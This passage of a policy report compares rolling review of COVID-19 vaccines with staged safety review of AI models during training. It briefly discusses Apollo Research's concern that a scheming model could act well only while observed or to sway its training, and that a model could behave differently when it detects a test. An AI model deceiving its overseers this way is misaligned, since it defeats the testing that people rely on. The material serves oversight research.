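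A rolling review of AI models would also need a freeze date for each batch and an exception for news that could change the decision. Testers would finish work on one snapshot even if the developer already had a newer one. The developer would have to tell them promptly about anything that might alter their view of the risk, such as a sudden improvement at hacking. The exception would probably come up more often than it did for vaccines, because a later snapshot is a changed model, while Pfizer's later data concerned the same vaccine.

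### The public committee

The FDA promised in its October guidance to hold an open meeting of its advisory committee before authorising any COVID-19 vaccine, and to publish the briefing papers at least two business days beforehand. In *US experts debate Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine in live event*, Ahmed (2020) judged the livestreamed debate more transparent than anything another regulator had done. The committee voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over. The vote did not bind the FDA, which issued the authorisation the next day.

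Archana Chatterjee, one of the four who voted no, thought the data on 16- and 17-year-olds were "thin". The 40,277 people eligible for the efficacy analyses included only 153 of that age. The FDA had asked the committee a single yes-or-no question, so a member worried only about teenagers could not vote yes for adults alone.

The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, also criticized how the meeting was run. Its *Hearing Without Listening* describes a chairman hurrying the discussion towards an outcome that "seemed all but preordained". The meeting ended straight after the vote, without the customary chance for members to explain their reasons. It was still valuable because it let outsiders see the evidence and hear the objections, but it was held three weeks after the request, probably too late to change much.

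### From authorisation to licence

Pfizer's vaccine remained unlicensed after 11 December. The FDA could revise or revoke the authorisation if new information warranted it. In April 2021, safety reports received after authorisation led the agency to recommend a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The FDA also expected Pfizer to continue its trial and apply for a licence as soon as possible. Fink told the committee that the agency typically wants at least six months' follow-up in a substantial number of participants before granting a licence.

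Early authorisation made some of this evidence harder to collect. Once a vaccine was available, people in the placebo group would want it, and if they got it, researchers would lose their comparison group. Pfizer proposed letting eligible placebo recipients switch to the vaccine. Janssen, which was developing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, warned that revealing who had received the vaccine and who had received the placebo "could have serious ramifications" for the trials. The FDA did not consider authorisation a sufficient reason to end the comparison, and it asked companies to plan for participants who left to get vaccinated.

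Pfizer and BioNTech used the rolling route for their licence application in 2021. They sent the first part on 7 May and the last on 18 May, and the FDA granted the licence on 23 August, 97 days after receiving the last part. The rolling submission lasted only 11 days, so it can't have saved much time. The FDA's familiarity with the vaccine from the emergency review probably helped more.

### How the two agencies compare

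| | FDA | EMA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review before the request | Informal, through advice and early data | Two formal cycles, from 6 October |
| Request or application | 20 November 2020 | 30 November 2020 |
| Decision | 11 December | 21 December |
| Days from request to decision | 21 | 21 |
| Trial data | Own analyses of the company's datasets | Normally relied on the company's analyses |
| Expert committee | Public meeting with an advisory vote | Private meetings, with an opinion to the European Commission |
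| Legal result | Emergency authorisation of an unlicensed vaccine | Conditional licence with six specific obligations |

The FDA and EMA each took 21 days. The FDA finished ten days earlier because Pfizer and BioNTech had filed there ten days earlier. EMA's formal cycles may still have helped, because the two agencies were deciding different things. By 10 December the FDA had found the manufacturing information adequate for emergency use, while EMA, which was considering a licence, still had questions about it. The FDA had also read some of the material in advance. The comparison suggests that early reading can help even without a formal procedure, though informal work is harder for outsiders to check or measure.

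The difference in how the FDA and EMA handled trial data may matter more for AI. The FDA reanalysed data on individual participants, which EMA did not routinely do in 2020 and began to pilot only in 2022. Reanalysis takes more staff and depends on a complete, stable dataset, so an agency can do less of it before the final results arrive, but it can reveal mistakes that would not show up in a company's own report. AI testers have a similar choice between reading a developer's test results and running the tests themselves on a snapshot of the model.

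## What happened when late vaccine data contradicted earlier findings

Rolling review saves time only if the early findings hold up, and later evidence cast doubt on the early findings for several COVID-19 vaccines. For the BioNTech, AstraZeneca and CureVac vaccines, problems emerged before EMA had decided, so it could withhold approval until it was satisfied. But rare blood clots were identified only after millions of people had received the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines. Regulators then had to choose between warning people, restricting the vaccines and stopping their use.

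### BioNTech and Pfizer: a product that changed after testing

One of EMA's major objections concerned BioNTech's switch from its trial manufacturing process to a commercial one, which was larger, started from a different kind of DNA template and purified the RNA differently. The switch mattered because cells make the virus's spike protein by reading the vaccine's RNA, and they generally can't make it from a broken strand. RNA integrity, the share of strands that are intact, is therefore one of the main measures of quality.

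In December 2020, hackers stole documents from EMA and later sent them to journalists. *The EMA covid-19 data leak, and what it tells us about mRNA* (*The BMJ*, 2021) describes an email that an EMA official sent on 23 November, halfway through the review of the manufacturing data. According to the email, RNA integrity was around 78% in the trial batches and 55% in the proposed commercial ones. Nobody yet knew what caused the difference or what it meant for safety and effectiveness. EMA said that the hackers had doctored some of the material but that individual emails were authentic. EMA's report gives no percentages but confirms that integrity fell in the first commercial batches.

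In its major objection, EMA raised the drop in integrity and also asked what the broken strands were and whether the trials justified the minimum integrity that BioNTech proposed for commercial batches.

BioNTech traced the drop to two of the RNA's building blocks, ATP and CTP. It had thought it was adding more than enough of both, but further production runs and small-scale studies showed that they could run short. When it added more, integrity rose to nearly the level of the trial batches. According to a leaked email of 25 November, the latest batches had 70–75% integrity. Health Canada later told *The BMJ* that it, the FDA and the EMA had no remaining concern about RNA integrity.

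The commercial batches still contained somewhat more broken RNA than the trial batches. In principle, a fragment could cause a cell to make an unintended protein, which could provoke an unwanted immune reaction. EMA judged the risk low, partly because of the trial participants' experience with similar impurities and partly because the fragments seemed so varied that there would be very little of any one of them. Most also appeared to lack the tail that a strand needs to work properly. But EMA called the fragments "poorly characterised", and it compared the two products using laboratory measurements, not a new trial.

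EMA therefore tightened several quality limits before licensing the vaccine and attached conditions to the licence. BioNTech had until July 2021 to identify the fragments and any proteins they might produce, and to check whether those proteins resembled human ones closely enough to cause an autoimmune reaction. It also had to introduce a routine test of the length of the RNA's tail and reassess the minimum RNA integrity as more data arrived. *The EMA covid-19 data leak, and what it tells us about mRNA* reports that EMA, the FDA and Health Canada all called that minimum confidential, so outsiders could not check whether regulators had based it on scientific evidence or on what the available batches could meet.

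The committee recommended the vaccine 28 days after the first email. The problem doesn't seem to have delayed the decision, which came earlier than planned. Rolling review probably helped, because EMA received the manufacturing data on 6 November and BioNTech could answer questions before it applied. Still, the company may already have been working on the fix.

### AstraZeneca: an accidental half dose

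AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford announced their first efficacy results on 23 November 2020. The results were hard to interpret because some participants had received about half the intended first dose. At that point, EMA had completed one review cycle on the vaccine, covering only laboratory data.

EMA's *Assessment report COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) traces the dosing error to the different methods that Oxford and a contract manufacturer used to count the virus particles in the vaccine. Their counts differed by a factor of about 2.3. An ingredient, polysorbate 80, had interfered with one of the methods. As a result, 1,716 participants in the British trial received a first dose of about 22 billion particles instead of 50 billion.

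The smaller dose appeared to work better. The first three rows below come from *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2* (Voysey, Clemens and colleagues, 2021). The last row is the result the EMA used, from a later data cutoff.

| Participants | COVID-19 cases, vaccine group | COVID-19 cases, control group | Efficacy | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
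| Two standard doses | 27 of 4,440 | 71 of 4,455 | 62.1% | 41.0–75.7% |
| Low dose, then standard dose | 3 of 1,367 | 30 of 1,374 | 90.0% | 67.4–97.0% |
| Both groups combined | 30 of 5,807 | 101 of 5,829 | 70.4% | 54.8–80.6% |
| Two standard doses, 4 to 12 weeks apart (EMA) | 64 of 5,258 | 154 of 5,210 | 59.5% | 45.8–69.7% |

EMA had told the company that combining the two groups could be acceptable if their immune responses were comparable. EMA expected the low-dose group to lower the efficacy estimate, but including that group raised the estimate from 62% to 70%.

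EMA thought the gap between doses was a more likely explanation for the low-dose group's higher efficacy than the size of the first dose. Supply delays and a late switch from one dose to two had left gaps of 3 to 23 weeks. Most people in the low-dose group had waited at least nine weeks, while most of the others had waited less. Among people who had waited at least 12 weeks, the low-dose group's antibody levels were no higher than the standard group's. A later pooled analysis of the trials, *Single-dose administration and the influence of the timing of the booster dose*, supported EMA's view. It found that two standard doses were about 81% effective when given at least 12 weeks apart and 55% effective when given less than six weeks apart. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to different gaps, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

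EMA licensed the vaccine for two standard doses and set the 90% figure aside. It also left two of the four trials out of the efficacy calculation because each had fewer than six cases (EMA, 2021). A fuller dataset, with a cutoff of 7 December, arrived too late for a complete assessment. As a condition of the licence, EMA required an analysis of those data by 5 March 2021. It also asked for the first results of a large trial in the Americas by 30 April.

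Because of the error, EMA also raised the minimum strength required of the vaccine, so that even at the end of its shelf life a dose would be stronger than the accidental low dose. Near the end of the review, an official laboratory reported that one batch might not be evenly mixed. EMA licensed the vaccine before AstraZeneca had found the cause, on condition that every factory sample its product at five points during filling, starting no later than February.

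The dosing error can't explain all of the 67 days between the announcement of the results and the licence. AstraZeneca sent its second batch of manufacturing and laboratory data on 11 December and its trial data on 24 December, and EMA needed only 36 days after that. The error's main effect was probably uncertainty. EMA remarked that dedicated trials to find the best dose might have helped before the large trials began, and reviewing data early could not have replaced those trials.

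### CureVac: eight months of review without a verdict

EMA began its rolling review of CureVac's vaccine on 12 February 2021, before anyone knew whether it prevented illness. By July, the final trial results showed an efficacy of 48%, according to Medical Xpress' *Germany's CureVac ditches first-generation COVID jab* (2021). This was just below the 50% minimum that the FDA had set in June 2020 and far below the results for the other two RNA vaccines. CureVac blamed the many circulating variants and differences in immune response between age groups.

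CureVac stayed in the review until 11 October, when it withdrew after 241 days, according to EMA's *Questions and answers on end of rolling review for CureVac’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021). By then EMA had received laboratory, manufacturing and trial data. BioPharm International's *EMA Ends Rolling Review of CureVac's COVID-19 Vaccine Candidate* adds that unresolved questions about the vaccine's quality could affect its balance of benefits and risks. CureVac had estimated that approval could not come before the second quarter of 2022, and it chose to concentrate on a newer vaccine.

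EMA stopped work and said it would not publish conclusions. CureVac could still request another rolling review or apply for a licence later, so some of the work might have remained useful to the company, but the public learned very little from eight months of assessment. If EMA had reviewed only complete files, CureVac would probably not have applied after seeing the 48% result, and the assessors could have worked on something else.

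The case also shows that a company can have good reasons to enter a review and later to leave it, without the regulator ever having to decide. By the time CureVac withdrew, competitors had already developed better vaccines. If CureVac's had been the only vaccine available, EMA would have faced a much harder choice.

### Clots too rare for the trials to find

When EMA licensed AstraZeneca's vaccine on 29 January 2021, it warned that some side effects might emerge only after millions of people had been vaccinated. Within weeks, doctors began reporting an unusual combination of blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, and low levels of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. The condition, now called thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS), can be fatal.

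The rule of three explains why a trial can easily miss a harm like this. Suppose each vaccinated person has a probability *p* of suffering it. The probability that none of *n* people does is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest risk still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the one at which that outcome would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small *p*,

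*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If no one among *n* people suffers the harm, the upper 95% bound on the risk is about 3/*n*. With no cases among the 12,018 people assigned to AstraZeneca's vaccine in the four trials that supported its EU application, the bound would be about 1 in 4,000. In April 2021 EMA estimated the actual risk at around 1 in 100,000, 25 times lower. At that rate, we would expect 0.12 cases in those trials. A trial would need about 300,000 vaccinated people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case, and one case would not prove that the vaccine was responsible.

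On 22 March 2021, just after several European countries had suspended its vaccine, AstraZeneca announced that a search for clots in the brain's veins had found none among the 21,583 vaccine recipients in its larger trial in the Americas. This was reassuring about common harms, but it could only show that the risk of these clots was below about 1 in 7,200.

In Johnson & Johnson's trial, a 25-year-old man developed a blood clot in the brain and low platelets after receiving the vaccine, and the company paused the trial in October 2020 to investigate. A single case among more than 21,000 vaccine recipients could have been a coincidence, and the trial resumed. The case looked much more significant once similar ones appeared among the public.

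### Warnings, pauses and restrictions

Regulators and national health authorities responded in steps:

| Date | Authority | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 March 2021 | Denmark | Suspends AstraZeneca's vaccine; Germany, France and Italy follow on 15 March |
| 18 March | EMA | Finds that benefits still outweigh risks, but adds a warning about clots |
| 7 April | EMA | Lists the clots as a very rare side effect |
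| 7 April | United Kingdom | Advises offering healthy adults under 30 another vaccine where possible |
| 13 April | FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Recommend a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine |
| 14 April | Denmark | Drops AstraZeneca's vaccine from its programme |
| 20 April | EMA | Finds a possible link between the clots and Johnson & Johnson's vaccine |
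| 23 April | FDA and CDC | Lift the American pause and add a warning |
| 5 May 2022 | FDA | Restricts Johnson & Johnson's vaccine |
| 1 June 2023 | FDA | Revokes the vaccine's emergency authorization at the company's request |

EMA took 27 days from the first national suspension to list the clots as a side effect. By 22 March, when about 25 million people in Europe had received the vaccine, it had examined 86 cases, 18 of them fatal. It kept the licence in place and left national governments to decide how to use the vaccine.

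After a discussion among member states, the EU health commissioner wrote to EMA asking it to look further at the vaccine's benefits and risks (EMA, *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine*). The agency compared the expected benefits with the risk of clots for different age groups and infection rates, assuming that the vaccine was 80% effective over four months. EMA's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), the statement published on 23 April, reported that the benefits increased with age and infection rates. EMA still considered that the benefits outweighed the risks for adults of all ages. These differences help explain why countries with the same evidence adopted different rules. Denmark had relatively little infection and other vaccines to use, so it gave up less by stopping use of this one.

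The US pause came 45 days after the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The FDA and CDC knew of six cases of the clotting condition among about 6.8 million doses, all in women under 50. They paused vaccination partly to alert doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make the condition worse. During the ten-day pause, the count rose to 15 cases among about 8 million doses. The agencies estimated the risk at about 7 cases per million doses for women aged 18 to 49 and much lower for other adults, and let vaccination resume with a warning.

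The FDA took another year to impose a lasting restriction. By March 2022, it had confirmed 60 cases, or just over 3 per million doses, and nine were fatal. It then limited the vaccine to adults who could not have another COVID-19 vaccine or would otherwise refuse vaccination. The estimated risk had not changed dramatically since the pause, but other vaccines had become plentiful, so there was less reason to accept it. AstraZeneca gave up its vaccine's EU licence in 2024 for commercial reasons.

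### Before and after a decision

A regulator needs no special power to deal with a late finding while a product is still under review. It can withhold approval until the company has an answer, as EMA could when it asked BioNTech about broken RNA. The company has a strong incentive to reply quickly. The main drawback is delay, which can still be serious in a pandemic because people may die waiting for a vaccine.

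An approved product stays in use if the regulator does nothing. To intervene, the regulator needs reports of harm, enough information about who has used the product to calculate how often harm occurs, and legal powers to warn, restrict or withdraw. It also has to act on limited evidence. The American pause was based on six cases, and EMA issued its first warning before it had established a link. Regulators could have kept people from a useful vaccine by acting too early, or exposed more of them to the clots by acting too late.

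Rolling review mainly helps with findings of the first kind. It lets assessors notice a manufacturing problem sooner, but it doesn't add participants to a trial, so it could not have revealed the clots. Faster approval exposes millions of people sooner to a risk that no trial was large enough to measure, but it also protects them sooner, and for these vaccines the protection far outweighed the risk.

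The same arithmetic applies to AI tests. If a model completes 1,000 test runs without a dangerous failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is still about 3 in 1,000, and a widely used model may handle millions of requests a day. The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. But extra test runs cost much less than extra trial volunteers, so AI testers could push the bound lower than vaccine researchers can.

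### Whether early involvement made regulators reluctant to refuse

A regulator may find it hard to refuse a product after spending months on it, discussing its problems with the company and adopting favourable interim opinions. EMA's record is at least consistent with this worry, because it doesn't appear to have formally refused any COVID-19 vaccine that entered rolling review. CureVac's vaccine, Russia's Sputnik V and the Chinese company Sinovac's vaccine all went through some rolling review but were neither licensed nor refused in the EU.

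However, I would expect few refusals even from an impartial regulator, because EMA's task force admitted only products with promising early results to rolling review, and companies could see the assessors' questions and withdraw before a negative opinion.

EMA's decisions on the two vaccines it did license are more informative. An agency that had become attached to AstraZeneca's vaccine could have adopted the company's combined efficacy figure of 70%, but EMA chose a lower one. For BioNTech's vaccine, it raised major objections during the review and tightened the quality limits. A regulator that simply wanted to finish would probably not have made these decisions.

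Some evidence points the other way. EMA said it had considered the emergency when it accepted BioNTech's incomplete data on RNA. It also licensed AstraZeneca's vaccine for all adults, although it had too few results to estimate efficacy in people over 55. For them, it relied on their immune responses and on experience with other vaccines. Germany's vaccination advisers looked at much the same trials and initially recommended the vaccine only for people under 65. But their job was to decide who should get which vaccine, and they could recommend another for older people, so the difference doesn't show that EMA was biased.

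The clotting cases tested whether regulators would defend their earlier decisions. Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine four weeks before EMA listed the clots as a side effect. EMA may have been slow to admit a problem, but it also had to judge the vaccine for the whole EU, including countries with far more infection than Denmark. The FDA had also been involved with Johnson & Johnson's vaccine from early in its development, yet it recommended a pause after only six cases, which suggests that it was not strongly attached to the product.

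EMA also had some separation between the people involved, since its safety committee led the investigation of the clots and a different committee, for human medicines, had recommended the vaccine. The separation was incomplete because the safety committee had reviewed AstraZeneca's plan for monitoring side effects before the vaccine was licensed, and the medicines committee later compared its benefits and risks.

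Rolling review was only one possible source of commitment. Governments wanted vaccines urgently and had often bought them in advance. Agence Europe's *CureVac withdraws its first Covid-19 vaccine, Commission ‘examines consequences’ on its contract* notes that the European Commission had agreed to buy 225 million doses from CureVac. Any pressure from such contracts would have existed even if EMA had waited for complete files. To isolate the effect of early involvement, we would need similar products that went through complete-file review in the same emergency, and there are hardly any.

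On balance, the four cases are evidence against the idea that early review makes regulators ignore bad news. They are much weaker evidence about close decisions, where a small bias could change the outcome and be almost impossible to detect. CureVac might have provided a better test, but it withdrew from review before EMA had to choose between refusing and licensing a vaccine with 48% efficacy.

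## What safety evidence exists at each stage of AI training

A vaccine company knows roughly what its application for approval must contain, so it can submit the laboratory data while the main trial is still running. AI developers have no standard application. Before anyone could review a model's safety evidence in batches, developers and external testers would need a submission calendar that lists what the developer can hand over at each stage of training and what testers could conclude from it.

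Testers could settle some questions early because what they examine should stay the same. For example, if they inspect a data centre's security before training starts, their conclusion should hold until someone changes the data centre. A test on a snapshot of the model can usually support only a provisional finding, which stands until later evidence contradicts it, because further training will change the model.

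### Before training

The most detailed staged scheme so far appears to be *Certified Safe*, the August 2024 proposal modelled on aircraft certification. It describes a hypothetical US regulator, the Federal AI Administration, and divides a model's life into five phases: early design, preparation for training, training, a demonstration that the model meets its requirements, and use after release. The developer needs the regulator's approval to move from one phase to the next.

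The full process applies only if the developer plans to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. In its application for a training authorisation, the developer describes the model's design, data and intended use, sets out a training schedule, and explains how it will prevent theft and accidents during training.

The developer must also predict the model's test scores at various snapshots, with a tolerance range around each prediction. It can base these predictions partly on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models that estimate how much better a model will predict text when trained with more computing power. Using that estimate to predict a specific ability, such as hacking, is harder, and the proposal acknowledges that the available methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

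The regulator would examine these predictions closely, because they determine how much security the training run needs. Developers have some reason to predict accurately, since overestimating progress means paying for unnecessary precautions and underestimating it risks a pause later. A developer could still protect itself by asking for wide tolerance ranges, which the scheme permits for particularly novel models.

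The EU already asks for a rougher forecast. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, which they can give as a range of dates or as probabilities. The first draft would have required developers to report the largest models to the EU two weeks before training started, according to The Decoder. In the final version, a developer must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release.

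### Pretraining

Once training begins under *Certified Safe*, the developer tests the agreed snapshots and compares the results with its predictions. Suppose it predicted that, a third of the way through training, the model would solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks, with a tolerance range of 30% to 50%. If the snapshot solves 45%, training continues as planned. If it solves 65%, the developer has to revise its predictions for later snapshots and persuade the regulator that training is still safe. It doesn't have to explain why the model did so well, which may be impossible.

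If the revised predictions are much higher than the old ones, the developer has to strengthen its security. The regulator can also pause the run in extreme cases, such as when a model already matches the best in the world after a third of its training and is likely to improve substantially.

A pretraining snapshot is only a text predictor, so it may fail a test simply because it doesn't follow instructions. *Certified Safe* therefore calls for techniques that draw out the model's full ability, such as a little extra training before the test. Even with these techniques, a high score is stronger evidence of an ability than a low score is of its absence.

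Testers could reach firmer conclusions about the training data, because the pretraining data stop changing when pretraining ends. They could finish reviewing those data for signs of tampering while post-training continues. The EU Code mentions such reviews as one source of information about risk.

While the model trains, the regulator also writes the safety requirements for its release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. Aviation regulators similarly start from standard rules and add special conditions for unusual designs. The Airbus A380 had 32 such conditions. For example, if tests during training suggested that an AI model could browse the internet by itself, the regulator could require it to follow websites' robots.txt files, which specify the pages automated visitors may access.

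The FDA published its effectiveness standard for COVID-19 vaccines before Pfizer's large trial began. If an AI regulator instead writes requirements during training, it can respond to unexpected abilities, but the developer can also argue against a requirement it already expects to fail. It would probably be safer to set the requirements for known dangers before training and allow only additions afterwards.

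### How the scheme has aged

*Certified Safe* assumes that developers release a new generation of models every one or two years. They now release new models every few months, as Sexton's memo for Third Way notes. The regulator would therefore have far less time to review each one, and several applications might overlap.

The computing threshold has held up less well. In August 2024 no model had reached 10^26 operations, and the proposal predicted that the largest future models would pass that mark. It acknowledged that better algorithms could undermine the threshold, citing a late-2023 model that outperformed a 2021 model with 40 times as many parameters. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations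 to train. The scheme would have missed them unless the regulator made an exception, which it could do for unusual designs or projected abilities.

The threshold also doesn't count the computing power that a model uses after training, when it works on a task. Some models do much better if they can work for longer. A threshold based on test scores would catch more of the dangerous models, but a developer knows its computing budget before training starts and gets test scores only once it has a model to test, so a regulator might need both thresholds.

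### Post-training

OpenAI acted on a provisional finding about its Astra model while the model was still in development. On 7 August 2026, the company concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards at that level even during development, regardless of release plans. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of this finding and partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it now believed the model met the threshold.

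The early finding was useful before anyone had confirmed it, because OpenAI could take precautions while it ran more tests. An early finding that Astra was harmless would have been less useful, because the model could still have learned to hack in the following weeks.

Apollo Research argues for outside scrutiny of post-training because tests on the finished model might miss scheming. That would happen only if the model held off on anything blatant while its developer could still see and stop it, and if its reasoning were too opaque for testers to predict how it would behave in other situations. Evidence from earlier in training would then help only if the model had been easier to understand at that point. Apollo thinks this is likely, but the argument is still theoretical because nobody has yet seen a schemer of this kind emerge in ordinary training.

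Apollo proposes three levels of access, and testing snapshots is the most limited. Testers would look for signs such as seeking power, or behaving well only to influence the training, while those signs are still visible. In the simpler version, testers send the developer a fixed set of tests and the developer returns transcripts of what the model did. Apollo thinks developers should start piloting this immediately. Testers would learn more if they could use the snapshots themselves, because they could follow up on anything odd. Either way, they would need to see the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Competitors could use large quantities of this text to train their own models, so Apollo suggests keeping the work on the developer's computers and limiting how much data can leave them.

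With deeper access, testers would see the examples the model imitated, the tasks it practised on, the rules for rewarding it, and records of its attempts. These records could show whether the model schemed during training and was rewarded for it, whereas a snapshot test shows only how it behaves in the testers' own scenarios. They could also help explain why it schemed. One faulty dataset would be fairly easy to fix, but slight encouragement to scheme across hundreds of tasks would not. Apollo worries that developers under pressure will too readily decide that they have the easier problem.

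This is also some of the most commercially sensitive information a developer has. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring snapshots that behave very differently. Developers could also run the testers' automated checks on the data and report the scores, though the testers would almost certainly need to see some raw data to improve those checks.

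The deepest review, that of the training process, examines the developer's own decisions. The developer would log each time it saw a problem and what it did about it. If a developer repeatedly responds to alarming passages in a model's reasoning by training the model on examples of more pleasant reasoning, it may teach the model to hide the warning signs without removing their cause. A test on the finished model would then find nothing alarming, and only the log would show why that result deserved less trust. Apollo expects developers to share a log more readily than their training data, but admits that nobody yet knows how much such correction is too much.

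OpenAI has started to assemble some of this evidence for itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Each case covers how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. Another employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

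This may be the current practice closest to a batch in a rolling review, because a decision to continue depends on a file about an unfinished model. However, OpenAI's own executives make that decision. The guidelines also give auditors enough access to check the case, but this is weaker than routinely sending it to an outside body.

### Safeguards and the finished system

Testers can start testing safeguards before the developer finishes them. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside testers tested it for weaknesses. For several months, they had access to snapshots from different stages of training, with safeguards at different stages of completion. OpenAI described this in its submission to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Early outside access therefore has a precedent, but it remains voluntary.

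These early tests can find weaknesses while the developer still has time to fix them. Testers could, for example, try a filter for questions about biological weapons on an older model. But they can't tell from this how well the full set of safeguards will work, because an attacker who gets past the filter may still be refused by the model or banned by the monitoring team. The full set also depends on how the developer will release the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containment during research, behaviour tests and close monitoring for use by staff, and protection against large-scale misuse for outside release.

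To save time at this stage, *Certified Safe* has the developer submit the evidence for each requirement as soon as it is ready, and the regulator start checking it immediately. The regulator also repeats a sample of the experiments itself. It still needs time at the end to consider all the evidence together, as EMA's committee did with the BioNTech vaccine. If the developer changes the model during this phase, it has to repeat a large, representative sample of the earlier tests. Automated tests may be cheap to repeat, but a trial with human novices would not be.

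### Which rules already require early evaluation

Signatories to the EU Code must run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. Each developer chooses the trigger points for these evaluations and must justify them. It might test after a certain amount of time or computing power, at the end of a development stage, or before widening access to the model or giving it new tools. Worrying results should lead to deeper assessment. Whatever the results, the developer must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, but it doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate".

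This last provision would let early evidence count towards the final decision, as in a rolling review. But the lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for evaluations, so many may not be good enough to reuse.

Developers' own policies vary more. METR's comparison of 12 companies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found that nine specified when they would evaluate their models. Eight of these had the following triggers in December 2025, and some may have changed since:

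| Developer | When it evaluates |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | Continually, including during training and before release |
| Anthropic | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), or after six months of accumulated improvements |
| Google DeepMind | At various points, for example after a pretraining or post-training run; full risk assessment for the first outside release |
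| Magic | Full set of danger tests once a model scores over 50% on a coding test at the end of a training run |
| Meta | Initial tests on a first snapshot; more if it performs well enough |
| Microsoft | During pretraining, after pretraining and before release, and at least every six months |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| OpenAI | Before release; also on a chosen snapshot if it expects a severe risk during development |

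Only some of these triggers would produce a predictable schedule. Microsoft's would, but "continually" could mean almost any interval. OpenAI used to have a more definite rule: its first framework called for tests at least every time effective computing power doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it meets EU and Californian rules, says only that risk assessment "may take place" during development, though it firmly commits the company to a set of tests before deployment.

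Under its policy, Anthropic would pause training if tests during pretraining showed that the unfinished model was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place. This resembles the pause in *Certified Safe*, except that Anthropic, the developer, would both run the tests and pause training.

Hardly any of these rules require developers to share results with outsiders during training. Signatories of the EU Code give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, so the office can see when a developer plans to test. The Code's section on lighter-touch tests doesn't require developers to report each result. Enforcement, including demands for information and access to models, was due to start on 2 August 2026 (*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)), but it is unclear how far the Commission would use these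 powers on a model still in training.

In the policies METR compared, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones, and Google DeepMind aimed to share information with authorities about serious risks it had not dealt with. California's SB 53 comes closer to regular submission because it requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. However, a summary contains much less than a tester would need to check the result.

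### A submission calendar

The calendar below combines *Certified Safe*, Apollo's proposals and the existing rules. No developer or regulator uses it, and it assumes that the developer would agree to share all the evidence in it. Post-training and work on safeguards would overlap in practice.

| Stage | What the developer can hand over | Question it helps to answer | When testers can settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
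| Plan | Danger thresholds and planned tests | What result would be unacceptable? | Early, with additions for unexpected abilities |
| Plan | Security and containment arrangements | Could someone steal the model, or could it get out? | Early, unless the arrangements change or the model exceeds its predictions |
| Plan | Predicted scores with tolerance ranges | How capable is the model likely to become? | Provisionally |
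| Pretraining | Records of the training data | Has anyone tampered with the data? | When pretraining ends |
| Pretraining | Capability tests on snapshots | Is the model developing as predicted? | Provisionally |
| Post-training | Capability and behaviour tests on snapshots | Is the model becoming dangerous or deceptive? | Provisionally |
| Post-training | Training examples, tasks, rewards and records of attempts | Did training reward bad behaviour? | For each completed part of the run |
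| Post-training | Log of problems and corrections | Did the developer train warning signs away? | Provisionally, until the last correction |
| Safeguards | Tests of separate filters, refusals and monitors | Does each part work? | Provisionally |
| Safeguards | Attacks on the complete set of safeguards | Can a determined user get through? | **Only at the end** |
| Final system | Capability and behaviour tests on the release version | Do the earlier findings still hold? | **Only at the end** |
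| Final system | The full safety argument, with all the results | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | **Only at the end** |

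## When a result on an unfinished model holds for the released one

A commercial vaccine should be the same product that was tested in the trial, so EMA made BioNTech explain the extra broken RNA in its commercial batches. AI developers, by contrast, keep training a model to make each snapshot more capable than the last. A tester who examines a snapshot in March has therefore examined a model that nobody will release, and has to work out how much of the finding still holds for the one released in May.

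### Why bad news lasts longer than good news

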